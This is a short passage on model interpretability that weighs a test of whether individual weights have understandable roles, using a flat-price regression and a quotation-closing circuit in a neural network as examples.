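Sparse training clearly helps. Counting the zero weights too would put the first model above 99 percent, but would not make its nonzero weights any easier to understand.

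The test is too strict in one respect. The constant of 50,000 euros in the flat-price formula would fail it, because the constant matters equally for every flat, and a rule that covers half of the flats can recover only about half of its effect. Some of the failed weights may also have a simple role that applies everywhere. The test is lenient in a more important respect, because a weight passes if a rule describes when it matters, even if nobody can say what it does. We can say what the weight on size in the flat-price formula does, since it adds 3,000 euros per square metre, so it meets this higher standard.

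If only 15 of the 101 parameters in the estate agency's expanded regression, or about 15 percent, had a known meaning, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues would put the model at their lowest level of transparency, however useful those 15 were. Researchers who work on neural networks, which are larger, usually ask only for an explanation of one behaviour at a time. By that standard, the circuit that closes quotation marks is decomposable because someone can explain each of its 12 nodes and 9 edges, but the network that contains it is not.
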